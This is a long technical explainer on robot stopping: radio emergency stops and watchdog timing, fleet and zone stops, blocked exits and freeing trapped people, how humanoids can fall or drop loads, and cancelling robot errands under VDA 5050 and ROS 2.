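With a wired button, a broken connection stops the robot. A radio link needs extra equipment to do the same, because a lack of signal could mean either that the remote is idle or that it has failed. So the remote sends a short message at regular intervals, even when nobody touches it. A timer on the cart, called a watchdog, restarts with every valid message and stops the cart if it runs out.

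IEC 62745, the international standard for wireless machine controls (2017), uses the term "passive stop" for a stop triggered by losing the remote's signal, and lists going out of range, a flat battery and interference as possible causes. In an active stop, somebody presses the button and the remote transmits a stop signal.

Suppose the watchdog timer is set to 0.5 seconds. If the link fails just before the plumber presses the button, his stop signal is lost and the cart keeps driving until the timer runs out. At 1.2 metres per second, the cart can travel up to 0.6 metres further, for a total of 2.4 metres instead of 1.8.

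#### False stops

A shorter watchdog reduces that distance but stops the cart more often for no reason. With a message every 50 milliseconds, the remote sends 72,000 an hour, and the 0.5-second watchdog runs out after ten losses in a row. If each message has a 30% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the expected number of false stops an hour is

72,000 × 0.7 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.3

The factor 0.7 is the chance that the message before the run got through. Without it, the formula would count a run of eleven losses twice. With it, the formula predicts that one cart would stop for no reason two or three times in an eight-hour shift at a 30% loss, but only about once in 150,000 hours at a 10% loss.

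Real radio losses are rarely independent. When the cart drives behind steel shelving or into a lift, or another transmitter drowns out the signal, consecutive messages are lost. Suppose the link works perfectly except for a gap of 0.6 seconds every ten minutes. Only 0.1% of the messages are lost, and the formula would predict no false stops in the lifetime of the universe. But each gap is longer than the watchdog's timeout, so the cart stops six times an hour.

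Sending messages twice as often helps if the losses are independent, because the watchdog then runs out only after 20 losses in a row, but it doesn't help with a 0.6-second gap. A one-second watchdog would not run out during that gap, but the cart could then travel 1.2 metres before a passive stop begins. Better radio coverage avoids this trade-off. A buyer should record the length of the gaps on site over a normal working week, because the average loss rate is a poor guide to them.

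FORT Robotics says that its device has minimal risk of signal drops in crowded radio environments, but does not give a drop rate in its announcement. The device is also certified to safety integrity level 3, a high grade on a scale parallel to performance levels. That grade concerns failures to stop when required, not how often the cart will stop needlessly.

#### Corrupted messages, pairing and reconnection

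A message altered by interference is more dangerous than a lost one if the cart accepts it as valid. Remotes therefore add a check code calculated from the rest of the message, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. Under IEC 62745, undetected errors may account for at most 1% of the dangerous failure rate specified for the function. If a stop is specified at one dangerous failure in ten million hours and the remote sends 72,000 messages an hour to one receiver, the limit is about one undetected error in 72 trillion messages.

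Each message also contains an address code, so a cart responds only to its paired remote. According to the standard, codes set at the factory are more robust than codes users can change. But pairing does not prevent a worker from taking the wrong remote from the charging rack and stopping a cart two floors up while the one in front of him keeps driving. Large matching numbers on carts and remotes make this mistake less likely.

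When the link returns, IEC 62745 requires the cart first to receive a neutral message, in which every command is off. Hazardous movement then needs a deliberate action, such as letting go of a control and pressing it again. Otherwise, if a worker kept holding a joystick forward after the link failed, the cart would lurch as soon as the link returned.

National committees voted until February 2026 on a draft second edition of IEC 62745, which can still change before publication. The draft would require at least performance level c and a structure that tolerates a single fault. It also covers deliberate attacks. Jamming the signal can only stop the cart, which is disruptive but usually safe, but an attacker who records and replays valid messages might prevent the watchdog from stopping the cart after the real remote has stopped transmitting. The draft notes that under IEC 60204-1 a radio device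 must not be the only means of triggering a machine's emergency stop, so the cart still needs a red button on its body.

### Stopping one robot, a zone or the whole fleet

ISO 13850 uses the term span of control for the machinery that a particular emergency stop halts. The span normally covers the whole machine but can be one section of it or a group of machines. Designers have to consider what a person at the button can see and whether stopping linked machines would create new hazards. The span must also be clear to that person.

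In the ladder example, the plumber only needs to stop one cart. He can see which cart is the problem, and the others can keep working. He would hesitate to press a button that stopped every cart on the site, and pressing it could leave a cart on another floor standing in a doorway.

A zone stop is useful when the danger is confined to one place, such as a corridor where rescuers are kneeling beside someone who has collapsed. The system then has to identify which robots are in the corridor. If it relies on the positions the planners report, a cart that can no longer determine its position may keep driving. A safer rule is to stop every cart unless the system can confirm it is outside the corridor.

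Stopping the whole fleet removes the need to know where each person is. For example, a warehouse might keep 100 robots in a cage because they have no sensors for detecting people, with a switch that stops them all whenever somebody opens the cage door. This is a protective stop, since the door triggers it, and it protects everyone who enters, including a visitor who doesn't know about the robots. But if workers go in six times a shift to pick up fallen boxes, for five minutes each time, the warehouse loses 50 of the shift's 800 robot-hours, plus the time to restart.

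Redpoint Positioning, which makes radio location systems, claims that its equipment lets people enter an area where robots are working without stopping the whole fleet, according to The Robot Report. That would recover much of the lost time. But the claim comes from the company selling the equipment, and a system that locates people by the tags they wear has to account for anyone who isn't wearing one. A warehouse could keep the door switch and let people bypass it only when the system has confirmed a working tag on each person going in.

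Fleet software often has its own stop function, which is not an emergency stop. Magazino's *How to use the fire alarm in ARC* describes one for the German company's picking robots. After a user taps a button and confirms, all robots in the zone finish their current item, stop and release their drive brakes so that people can push them aside. A robot that has lost its network connection for several minutes does the same. Afterwards, someone has to clear each robot separately. This is a reasonable way to shut down a warehouse, but it is far too slow to help someone whose hand is caught in a gripper.

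### Blocked exits

An emergency stop halts a cart wherever it is, which may be in front of a fire exit. MiR's *In case of fire* recommends including robots in the site's contingency plan so that they do not stop in front of exits, fire extinguishers or first-aid equipment such as eye washes and defibrillators.

Fleet stops make a blocked exit much more likely. Suppose each cart spends 5% of its time in a spot where it would block an escape route if stopped. Stopping one cart at a random moment then has a 5% chance of blocking a route. If somebody stops 20 carts at once and their positions are independent, the chance that at least one blocks a route is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

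Magazino's robots stay where they are in fire alarm mode but are easy to push. MiR sells a module that instead makes robots leave predefined zones when there is a fire alarm signal, and they can resume their tasks afterwards, according to MiR's *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations*. People need time and strength to push a robot out of the way, and a robot can drive away only if the network and fleet software are working and its path is clear. Neither approach helps if someone has pressed the emergency stop on a cart in the doorway, because its brakes are on and it must ignore the order to leave.

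Corridor width can be a more dependable solution. HCAI's *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals*, a handout from California's health facilities agency, calls for hospitals with automated vehicles to provide the building code's minimum escape width. If a corridor has that much room beside a parked cart, people can get out whatever state the cart is in. The handout also calls for hospitals to show that the vehicles will not open the door of their charging room when there is smoke inside. A fire plan that sends every cart back to its charger could therefore leave carts queuing outside a closed door, so the plan needs another place to park them.

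### Freeing a trapped person

If the plumber presses the button a moment too late and the cart stops with a wheel on his colleague's foot, the brakes that stopped the cart also hold it there.

ISO 13850 allows the emergency stop to include actions besides stopping, such as reversing a movement. If a cart has stopped on someone's foot, reversing it is risky because another person may be behind it and the wheel may roll over the foot again. For industrial robot installations, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on preventing people from being trapped inside the guarded area and on moving the robot without drive power.

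On many carts, workers can release the brakes and push, but springs hold the brakes shut, so releasing them takes electricity. MiR's *Manual brake release* says that the battery must be connected for the release switch to work. The HD-1500 also needs battery power, and its brakes can be released only after someone has pressed the emergency stop. Its manual allows only qualified people who have read the instructions to move it by hand, and there may be no such person on shift.

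A flat or disconnected battery leaves the cart locked on the trapped foot. On a ramp, rescuers need to hold or chock the cart before releasing the brakes, because a 200-kilogram cart on a slope of 5 centimetres per metre pulls downhill with the force of a 10-kilogram weight.

Workers can also move the HD-1500 with a handheld pendant, but only after someone has released the emergency stop. Releasing it restores power to the motors, so if a person is pinned under the cart, a slip of the thumb could drive it further onto their foot. Pushing the cart by hand is usually safer if enough people are there. If they cannot move it, they need a jack or lever strong enough for the loaded cart, which the site has to keep near where the carts run.

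Releasing the brakes can also complicate the restart. MiR's release switch disconnects some of the sensors that the cart uses to work out its position. After people have pushed the cart clear, someone should check its position on the map before sending it on, or it may drive off as if it were still in its old position.

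## Robots that fall or drop a load when power is cut

Most machines are harmless without power, so safety engineers rely on being able to cut it whatever else has gone wrong. When a cart on the building floor loses power, for example, springs clamp its brakes and it stays where it is. But a robot that uses power to hold up a box in its gripper or its own body can drop the box or fall when the power is cut.

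A humanoid has two small feet and joints that usually give way without power, so its software has to keep correcting its balance even when it stands still. ISO calls this actively controlled stability, a term that also covers some four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. A cart standing still doesn't need it because its wheels are far enough apart to keep it upright.

### How hard a falling robot hits

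A rough estimate treats the robot as a rigid rod of height L and mass m, with its weight spread evenly, tipping over about its feet. Its centre of mass drops by half its height, which releases the energy mgL/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared). All of that energy goes into rotation. A rod turning about one end has a moment of inertia of mL²/3, so

mgL/2 = ½ × (mL²/3) × ω²

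This gives a rotation rate of ω = √(3g/L) as the rod reaches the floor. The top of the rod moves at ω times L, which is

v = √(3gL)

The head of a robot 1.7 metres tall hits the ground at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. An object dropped from 2.55 metres, one and a half times the robot's height, lands at the same speed. The mass cancels out, so a light robot's head lands as fast as that of a heavy robot of the same height.

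The energy of a fall depends on the robot's mass. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) lists Digit 5, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, at 180 centimetres and 128.8 kilograms. If it fell like a rod, it would release about 1,100 joules, while a 200-kilogram cart moving at 1.2 metres per second has about 140 joules of kinetic energy.

Treating a falling robot as a rod gives only an approximate speed. If all the robot's weight were at half height, its top would land at about 8 metres per second instead of 7. If the knees fold, the robot may land more slowly and closer to its feet, but the direction of the fall is harder to predict.

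A rod 1.7 metres tall that starts at rest, leaning 5 degrees, takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. A bystander who needs a second to react has 0.2 seconds left, which is too short to take a step. So people have to be out of reach before the fall starts. The danger zone is a circle with a radius of at least the robot's height. For a 1.7-metre robot, that is an area of at least about 9 square metres. Raised arms, a load or a last stumbling step make it bigger.

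### Five responses and the faults they survive

Designers have five main ways to deal with this. The table compares what each does when someone presses stop on a healthy robot, when the balancing software fails and when the battery fails.

| Response | Healthy robot | Balancing software fails | Battery fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and keep balancing under power | Stands still | Falls | Falls | The danger lasts as long as the robot stands |
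| Sit or kneel, then cut power | Ends up low and stable | Falls unless it is already down | Falls unless it is already down | Takes time and space, and someone has to get it up again |
| Collapse in a controlled way | Comes down near its feet | Works only if a separate controller can move the joints | Works only if the joints resist movement without power | May damage the robot and its load, or hurt someone at its feet |
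| Use a wide wheeled base | Brakes clamp | Brakes clamp | Brakes clamp | Cannot climb steps, and can still tip with a high load |
| Keep people outside the fall zone | Nobody is in reach | Nobody is in reach | Nobody is in reach | Floor space, and no work side by side |

Only the last two protect people from every fault in the table. A robot that must balance while working among people needs one of the first three, which all depend on some part of the robot still working.

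### Standing still under power

IEC 60204-1 normally requires an emergency stop to end with the power off. Where cutting the power would add danger, it allows the machine to make a controlled stop and keep its motors powered afterwards. ISO 13850 allows only emergency stops that end with the power off (categories 0 and 1), so a manufacturer who relies on the IEC exception should expect to justify it in the risk assessment.

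The exception allows a powered standstill but does not make it reliable. If a robot arm drifts while its motors are holding it in place, the safety controller can cut the power and let the brakes clamp. A biped that begins to topple has no such fallback, because cutting the power would not stop the fall.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) investigates how far engineers can certify a humanoid's stop today. All four researchers work for Siemens, which makes much of the safety equipment they used. They put a G1 EDU, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres, where it walked between two stations along a conveyor and moved a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams, guarded the open side.

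The safety function is triggered when something breaks the light curtain or somebody presses the emergency stop. The robot must then reach a stable, balanced standstill and must not move again until a person has acknowledged a reset on the control screen. It must also stand still if it loses radio contact. In its safe state, the robot therefore stands upright with its motors running.

#### What engineers could certify

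Ding and colleagues divide the stop into detection (the light curtain and the button), evaluation (the safety computer) and reaction (what makes the machine stop). They compare this with Siemens' published example of an emergency stop on a conventional machine, where two contactors (heavy-duty switches) cut the power.

| Part of the stop | Dangerous failures per hour, conventional machine | Humanoid cell |
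|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Engineers can calculate a figure by established methods |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Engineers can calculate a figure by established methods |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | No figure exists |
| Whole stop | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, performance level e | No figure exists |

The conventional machine's total dangerous failure rate is one in about 136 million hours. No one can calculate this rate for the humanoid because balancing software takes the place of the contactors, and nobody has established how often that software fails or what share of its faults the robot would detect. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. A fail-passive machine becomes safe when its power goes off and stays safe without energy or computation, while a standing humanoid needs both to stay upright.

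They also installed industrial control software on the robot's own computer to receive the stop command through a standard interface. This narrowed the uncertified part to the handover between that software and the balancing software. The handover remained uncertified because the robot's computer is ordinary commercial hardware with no safety rating. They do not claim a performance level for the complete robot.

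The researchers tentatively say the standstill resembles a category 1 stop, but the category depends on whether and when the robot finally cuts its power. If the power stays on, the stop fits the definition of category 2.

#### How long the stop takes

Stopping a walking robot too abruptly can push it further off balance than its software can correct, so a harder stop is not always safer. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put the foot down before it can stop. The safety distance has to allow for this slowest case.

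In the study, detection, evaluation and radio transmission took at most about 0.1 seconds, and the robot took another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. The researchers therefore give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. That figure uses the longest measured radio delay, 39 milliseconds, but the watchdog stops the robot only after a delay of 192 milliseconds. With a delay that long, the worst case is about 1.3 seconds.

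The standard formula for placing a light curtain multiplies the robot's stopping time by a person's walking speed, taken as 1.6 metres per second, and adds a small allowance for reaching through the beams. With a stopping time of 1.3 seconds, the curtain has to be at least 2.1 metres from the robot, which is more than the length of the cell's shorter side. This distance does not account for the robot walking towards the curtain or falling through it.

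The researchers report trial results only for loss of communication. They cut the link in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This shows that the idea works, but 12 successes are weak evidence about how often the robot would fall. If it fell in 22% of such stops, 12 stops in a row without a fall would still happen about one time in 20. A one-inch cube also hardly tests the robot's balance. They do not report how the robot behaves when somebody presses the button during a step, which is what someone standing next to it would most need to know.

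Ding and colleagues mention another approach, in which a learned monitor predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before the robot loses that ability. This could prevent some falls, but because the monitor learns from data, it does not by itself give engineers a failure rate they could certify.

### Sitting and kneeling

A robot that sits down before its power goes off no longer needs working software to stay safe. If it had to stand until someone reset it, it could eventually run out of battery and fall. Digit 5, for example, runs for up to 90 minutes on a charge, according to InfoCity. The rules forbid any new movement before a reset, so designers have to treat sitting down as the last step of the stop.

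The third generation of Digit, an earlier version of Agility Robotics' humanoid robot, at first had only a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot would fall if it had trouble communicating with the controller. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. The aim is to keep the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d.

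That level does not establish how reliably Digit stays upright. A safety controller can issue a stop command very reliably, but the robot may still depend on its balancing software to carry it out. Buyers should ask whether the level covers the whole stop, including the last step the robot takes, and what posture the robot is in when the power goes off.

In September 2026, Agility introduced Digit 5, a robot it says can work near people without barriers. The company says Digit 5 uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect people nearby and responds by "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). A promotional video shows the robot dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

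Sitting down in time is harder than it looks in the video. Suppose a person walking at 1.6 metres per second comes round a corner 3 metres from a robot that is 1.8 metres tall. After walking 1.2 metres, they are close enough for the robot to fall on them, so it has 0.75 seconds to detect them and sit down. If someone is already at arm's length, standing still may be safer, because the robot's knees or the box it is carrying may hit them as it sits.

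These are also protective responses, so they do not show what happens when a person presses the emergency stop or when the software that controls the sitting has failed. If detection relies on AI, it is also difficult to show that the neural network is reliable enough for a safety function. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says the company is still building its safety case, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Customers are due to get early access in the first half of 2027.

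A sitting robot is also an obstacle. Two people can release a cart's brakes and push it away from a fire exit, but a 129-kilogram humanoid has no wheels, so a site that uses one needs a trolley or hoist to move it.

### Collapsing on the spot

The German company Neura Robotics makes an 80-kilogram (176-pound) two-legged robot called 4NE1. The company's founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Mint, that the robot tries to recover its balance when it detects a problem, such as an unresponsive knee joint. If it can't, he said, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

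This would make the danger zone smaller, because the robot comes down near its feet instead of toppling at full length. But if its centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres, the fall still releases about 470 joules, more than three times the energy of the moving cart. Joints that resist the movement can absorb much of this energy, but if the joints are limp, it goes into the floor or a person crouching beside the robot.

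A collapse also relies on the joints that still work. If one knee locks and the other folds, the robot may topple sideways. Reger's claim is plausible for some faults, but a buyer should ask for test results with each leg joint disabled in turn and with the power fully off.

### Wheels and barriers

A wheeled base avoids most of these problems. The Californian company Dexmate puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base to keep the centre of mass low, and its co-founder, Yuzhe Qin, told the Wall Street Journal that the robot "will not fall". That depends on how the robot brakes and what it is holding. Under steady braking, a wheeled robot starts to tip forwards when its deceleration exceeds

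a = g × b/h

where h is the height of its centre of mass and b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels. If h is 0.5 metres and b is 0.25 metres, the limit is 4.9 metres per second squared. If the robot reaches forwards with a heavy box held high, h might rise to 1 metre and b shrink to 0.15. The limit is then 1.47, just below the braking rate of 1.5 assumed earlier for the cart on the building floor. The robot should therefore drive more slowly and brake more gently when its arms are up.

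The simplest way to protect people from a balancing robot is to keep them away from it. Agility says that every robot it has deployed works behind physical barriers. A barrier has to be either out of reach of a falling robot or strong enough to stop it.

Barriers take up a lot of room. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20. If he meant feet, the walled cells would cover about 2,800 square metres. Diez sells robots meant to work without cells, but his point about space is fair. The same article calls legged humanoids less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar machines on wheels. A buyer whose floor has no steps should ask whether the robot needs legs.

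### Holding on to a load

Even a robot that cannot fall may drop what it is carrying. A 22.7-kilogram box, the most Digit 5 can lift according to InfoCity, lands at about 5.4 metres per second after falling 1.5 metres, with an energy of about 330 joules. Whether the robot drops it when the power goes off depends mainly on the gripper:

- **Jaws** may need power to stay closed. If a spring closes them and power opens them, they keep their grip during a power cut. A screw drive that the load cannot turn backwards does the same.
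- **Suction cups** lose their grip as air leaks in. A valve that traps the vacuum buys some time, but less on rough cardboard than on glass.
- **Electromagnets** let go at once. Some magnetic grippers use permanent magnets instead and need power only to release the load.

The arm has to hold as well. If its joints have no brakes, it sinks under the load even though the gripper stays shut.

An emergency stop should leave the gripper closed if it is holding a load overhead. But a gripper that stays closed without power will also keep a person's hand trapped, so the robot needs a separate manual release. The release should open the gripper slowly or only after someone has supported the load.

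One solution is a two-level stop. The first level halts the arms but keeps power on for the gripper and any balancing legs, and the second cuts all power. If each level has its own button, a frightened person has to work out which one is safe, and an emergency stop should never require anyone to consider its effects. A better design uses one red button to start the first level, and the safety controller then cuts all power once the load is secure and the robot is sitting.

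On a humanoid, the load also affects balance. If a 128.8-kilogram robot holds a 22.7-kilogram box 40 centimetres in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forwards by about 6 centimetres. If the gripper suddenly lets go while the robot is trying to stop, the centre of mass moves back by the same distance, and the robot can fall after dropping the load.

Ding and colleagues note that interrupting a robot while it is handling an object may leave the object in an unknown state. Someone should check that the robot has a firm grip on the object before the robot restarts.

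### Whether makers take the stop seriously

At the Automate trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, accused her industry of neglecting safety. "We don't even have the basic — that easy big red button" that stops a robot, she said (Tech Briefs, 2025). She also said that no humanoid was cooperatively safe, meaning safe to share a space with people as long as they and the robot don't touch the same objects. She listed payload control among seven problems the industry had to solve before humanoids could leave their cells.

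Wise had a commercial interest, because Agility presents safety as its advantage over competitors. But Agility's own robots were behind barriers too, so she was not exempting her employer. Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in 2026 that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by the robots. This is modest reassurance, because few companies use the robots and many of the machines work in cells.

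Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025, claiming it had fired him days after he raised safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). As Gizmodo reads the complaint, he tried to get an emergency stop button added to protect employees near the robots, and Figure cooperated at first but then more or less abandoned the effort. The law firm DDG says he recommended in writing that Figure maintain a certified emergency stop. Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports the allegations that Figure removed the stop's certification and that staff stood near the robots without reliable stop controls.

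These summaries do not make clear whether Figure abandoned a certified stop or never finished one. According to Thubron in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court. No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early October 2026, so the claims remain unproven.

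A humanoid needs a stop even if stopping it might make it fall. Gruendel alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door. Someone that close could be hurt by the arm or by the robot falling. A stop that halts the arms at once while the legs keep balancing would address both dangers, as long as halting the arms does not unbalance the robot.

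### The standard in preparation

No published ISO safety standard covers industrial robots that balance actively. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the British standards body's copy of the proposal for such a standard, explains why. ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots from its rules on driverless trucks, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

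ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. ISO listed it as a committee draft open for consultation in June 2026, and TecnoAndroid reported in September that the committee was still reviewing it and that a vote by ISO's member countries would follow. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the trade association A3, expects publication around May 2028 and calls the three-year schedule fast for a standard, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard.

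The draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it will not apply to a humanoid serving customers in a restaurant. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a later part will cover installing it at a particular site.

Digit 5 is due to go on general sale by the end of 2027, some months before the standard is likely to appear, so its first buyers will have to write their own requirements for the stop into the contract. These should state what posture the robot must end up in, how long it may take to get there when it has its heaviest load and one foot in the air, and how far away people must stay in case it falls.

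## Calling back a robot that has the wrong item

A robot cart has left the stores with a box of 15-millimetre pipe elbows, but the plumber needs 22-millimetre ones. An emergency stop would halt the cart but would not change its delivery task. The stock record would still wrongly show that a box of 22-millimetre elbows had left the shelf, and the plumber would still not have the right elbows.

A recall has to put the errand, the record and the delivery right. It is less urgent than an emergency stop but has more steps:

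1. **Pause the cart,** so that it gets no further away while the storekeeper decides what to do.
2. **Cancel the errand,** so that the cart does not continue the delivery when the pause ends.
3. **Decide what to do with the box.** It may have to go back, but the plumber or somebody nearby may also be able to use it.
4. **Return or exchange it.** The cart drives to the stores, or a worker meets it on the way with the right box.
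5. **Correct the stock record** to match the shelves.
6. **Reissue the errand** with the right item, and tell the plumber when to expect it.

Turning the cart back saves twice the distance it still had to go. With 50 metres left, that is 100 metres, or 83 seconds. With 5 metres left, the saving is only 8 seconds, and the main benefit is that the plumber doesn't open the box and fit the wrong part.

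A paused cart is also an obstacle that other robots need to plan around. In the forum thread *Why the robot becomes inactive when the task is interrupted*, a user describes interrupting one robot's task in a test with Open-RMF, open-source software that coordinates fleets of robots. The robot dropped out of the traffic schedule, and a second robot collided with it. A developer replied that this was expected, because the software stops making assumptions about what an interrupted robot is doing. A buyer should ask whether a paused robot stays on the schedule.

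### Cancelling an order in VDA 5050

Sites often need one central program, called fleet control, to direct carts from several makers. The German car industry's association, VDA, publishes a voluntary standard for the messages between fleet control and the carts, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), usually called VDA 5050. The current release is version 3.0.0, according to *What is the VDA 5050?* by IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the technical work.

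An order in VDA 5050 lists points, the stretches of route between them, and actions along the way, such as picking up or dropping a load. Fleet control releases the first part of the route and can still change the rest. If no further release arrives, the cart stops at the end of the released part.

The standard has no predefined recall, so fleet control has to build one from several messages:

| Message | What the cart does |
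|---|---|
| `startPause` | Stops driving without continuing to the next point, suspends any action that allows it, and keeps its order |
| `cancelOrder` | Gives up the order and becomes idle |
| A new order | Accepts a route to the stores and an instruction to drop the box there |
| `stopPause` | Drives off |

Every robot that follows the standard must support the pause and cancel commands. If the pause ends before the cancellation takes effect, the cart resumes the delivery.

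Cancelling can take a while. A cart that plans its own path must stop as soon as possible, but one that follows fixed lines may continue to the next suitable point. Actions that have not started are cancelled and count as failed. An action in progress, such as lowering a box, also stops and counts as failed if it can be interrupted. Otherwise, it runs to its end. The cart reports the cancellation as finished only when all movement and actions have ended.

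Fleet control has to wait for that report before it sends the cart back. A cart with an active order rejects a different order and continues with the one it has. So if the cancellation gets lost and fleet control sends the return order anyway, the cart keeps going towards the plumber with the wrong elbows.

These commands can be lost because VDA specifies "best effort" delivery for them, so the network does not confirm their arrival. However, the cart lists each immediate command it has received in its status report, so fleet control can notice that one is missing and resend it.

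If the cart loses its connection, it follows its order to the end of the released route. If that route includes the plumber's room, the cart will deliver the wrong box, and nobody can call it back. Fleet control can reduce this risk by releasing the route in short stretches. If it releases no more than 12 metres ahead of the cart, a cart that loses contact stops within about 10 seconds. But any radio gap longer than that will also stop carts that have the right box.

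Three other rules affect how a site sets up its controls:

- **Only fleet control can send a cancellation.** A recall button on the cart's screen therefore has to send a request to fleet control and does nothing where there is no signal. A pause can work from a switch on the cart itself.
- **A remote `stopPause` can restart a cart that somebody paused by hand,** if the installer has configured it that way. That setting is dangerous wherever people reach into the cart to load it.
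- **Switching to manual mode clears the order.** A worker who does this just to steer round a pallet ends the errand by accident. The standard has a separate "intervened" mode that keeps the order for afterwards.

### Cancelling a goal in ROS 2

Fleet control sends messages to the cart, where other software carries them out. Many developers build that software with ROS 2, a set of open-source tools for robots. Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) describe how ROS 2 handles long jobs. One program, the client, sends a goal such as "drive to room 12" to another, the server, which reports its progress and then the result.

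The client can only ask for a cancellation, and the server may refuse. If the server accepts, the goal enters a state called "canceling", which leaves time for any clean-up, according to a definition quoted by a user in the forum thread *What does "ACCEPTED" and "CANCELING" states do in the action state machine?* The cart might use that time to lower a half-raised box. The final outcome comes in a separate message, so a storekeeper's screen should not show "recalled" when the server has only accepted the request.

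ROS's *CancelGoal* defines which goals a request cancels:

| Goal ID | Time | What the request cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Blank | That goal |
| Given | Given | That goal, and every goal accepted up to that time |
| Blank | Given | Every goal accepted up to that time |
| Blank | Blank | All goals |

Programmers can trigger the case in the last row by accident. If a fault leaves both fields empty, a recall meant for one errand cancels every goal on that server. The server replies that it accepted the request, rejected it, found no goal with that ID, or found that the goal had already ended.

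Developers also have to write the server so that it can react in the middle of a job. In the question *Handling long actions in rclpy (with cancellation)*, clyde (2022) reported that cancelling a long job seemed to have no effect, and suspected that the running job was blocking the program. The poster later found official examples that handle this properly. A buyer can test for this problem by cancelling an errand while the cart is driving and again while it is lifting.

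The two systems can run on the same cart. For example, NVIDIA's *vda5050_action_handler* lets developers add their own code to a ROS program that carries out VDA 5050 actions. The test should therefore run from the storekeeper's screen to the wheels, because a cancellation can work in one layer and fail in the next.

### What happens to the load

Cancelling an order leaves the cart idle with the wrong elbows still on board. In Open-RMF, by contrast, a cancelled task generally means that the robot should give up its errand and get rid of anything encumbering it as quickly as possible, according to *Class Task*. A "killed" task brings the robot to a safe idle state as soon as possible, even if it is still loaded. In the forum thread *Kill task vs Cancel Task*, a developer says that operators cancel tasks, while the software kills those that cannot proceed, for instance because a box blocks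 the corridor.

The storekeeper wants to cancel the task, but ending it "as quickly as possible" could be a problem, because when the cart is 5 metres from the plumber, the quickest way to unload the elbows is to deliver them. Someone has to specify that the box goes back to the stores. Open-RMF's *rmf_task* lets users do this by defining a different response to cancellation for each phase of a task.

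A developer who posts as mxgrey wrote in *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF* in March 2025 that there is no generally sound way to move a started task to another robot. If the first robot has already picked up its load, the second might have to collect an identical one or wait for someone to transfer the original. Mxgrey suggests offering the operator different options depending on how far the task has progressed.

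A wrong item makes one of those choices easier, because the box doesn't need to be transferred. If a second cart is free, it can leave at once on a new errand with 22-millimetre elbows while the first one returns, so the plumber waits only for the second cart's trip.

### A recall in four states

The cart can be in four states when the storekeeper taps "recall", and the same tap has to do something different in each.

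| State | What the recall should do | If it arrives late | If it arrives twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | Keep the cart at the stores; finish or reverse the current lift; swap the box | The cart has left and has to come back | The cart stays where it is |
| Under way | Pause, cancel, and return to the stores with the box | The cart drives further, or reaches the plumber | The return trip continues |
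| At handover | Hold the cart still; stop or finish the transfer; ask the plumber who has the box | The plumber has the wrong elbows | The cart stays still until the plumber answers |
| Already handed over | Leave the cart's present errand alone; warn the plumber; offer a new errand to collect the box | The plumber may have fitted the elbows | The software creates only one collection errand |

When a pick-up is interrupted, the status of the lifting action can mislead the storekeeper. Under VDA 5050, the cart reports the action as failed, but the box may be halfway onto the cart. Fleet control should use the cart's separate report of its load. Some carts cannot detect a load and leave that report out, so a person has to check whether the box is on board.

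The handover is the most dangerous moment to recall the cart, because a recall ends with the cart driving away. The plumber may have both hands in the box, where the cart's scanner can't detect them because it sweeps a flat plane well below. The cart should stay put until the plumber taps the screen to confirm that he is clear. If the cart cannot interrupt the transfer, the transfer will finish, and the cancellation will count as successful even though the plumber has the wrong pipe elbows.

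After the handover there is no order left to cancel, so a VDA 5050 cart reports the cancellation as failed, with the warning `NO_ORDER_TO_CANCEL`. That message is correct but does not help the storekeeper, who needs to stop the plumber from using the elbows. The screen could offer to call the plumber and send a cart for the box.

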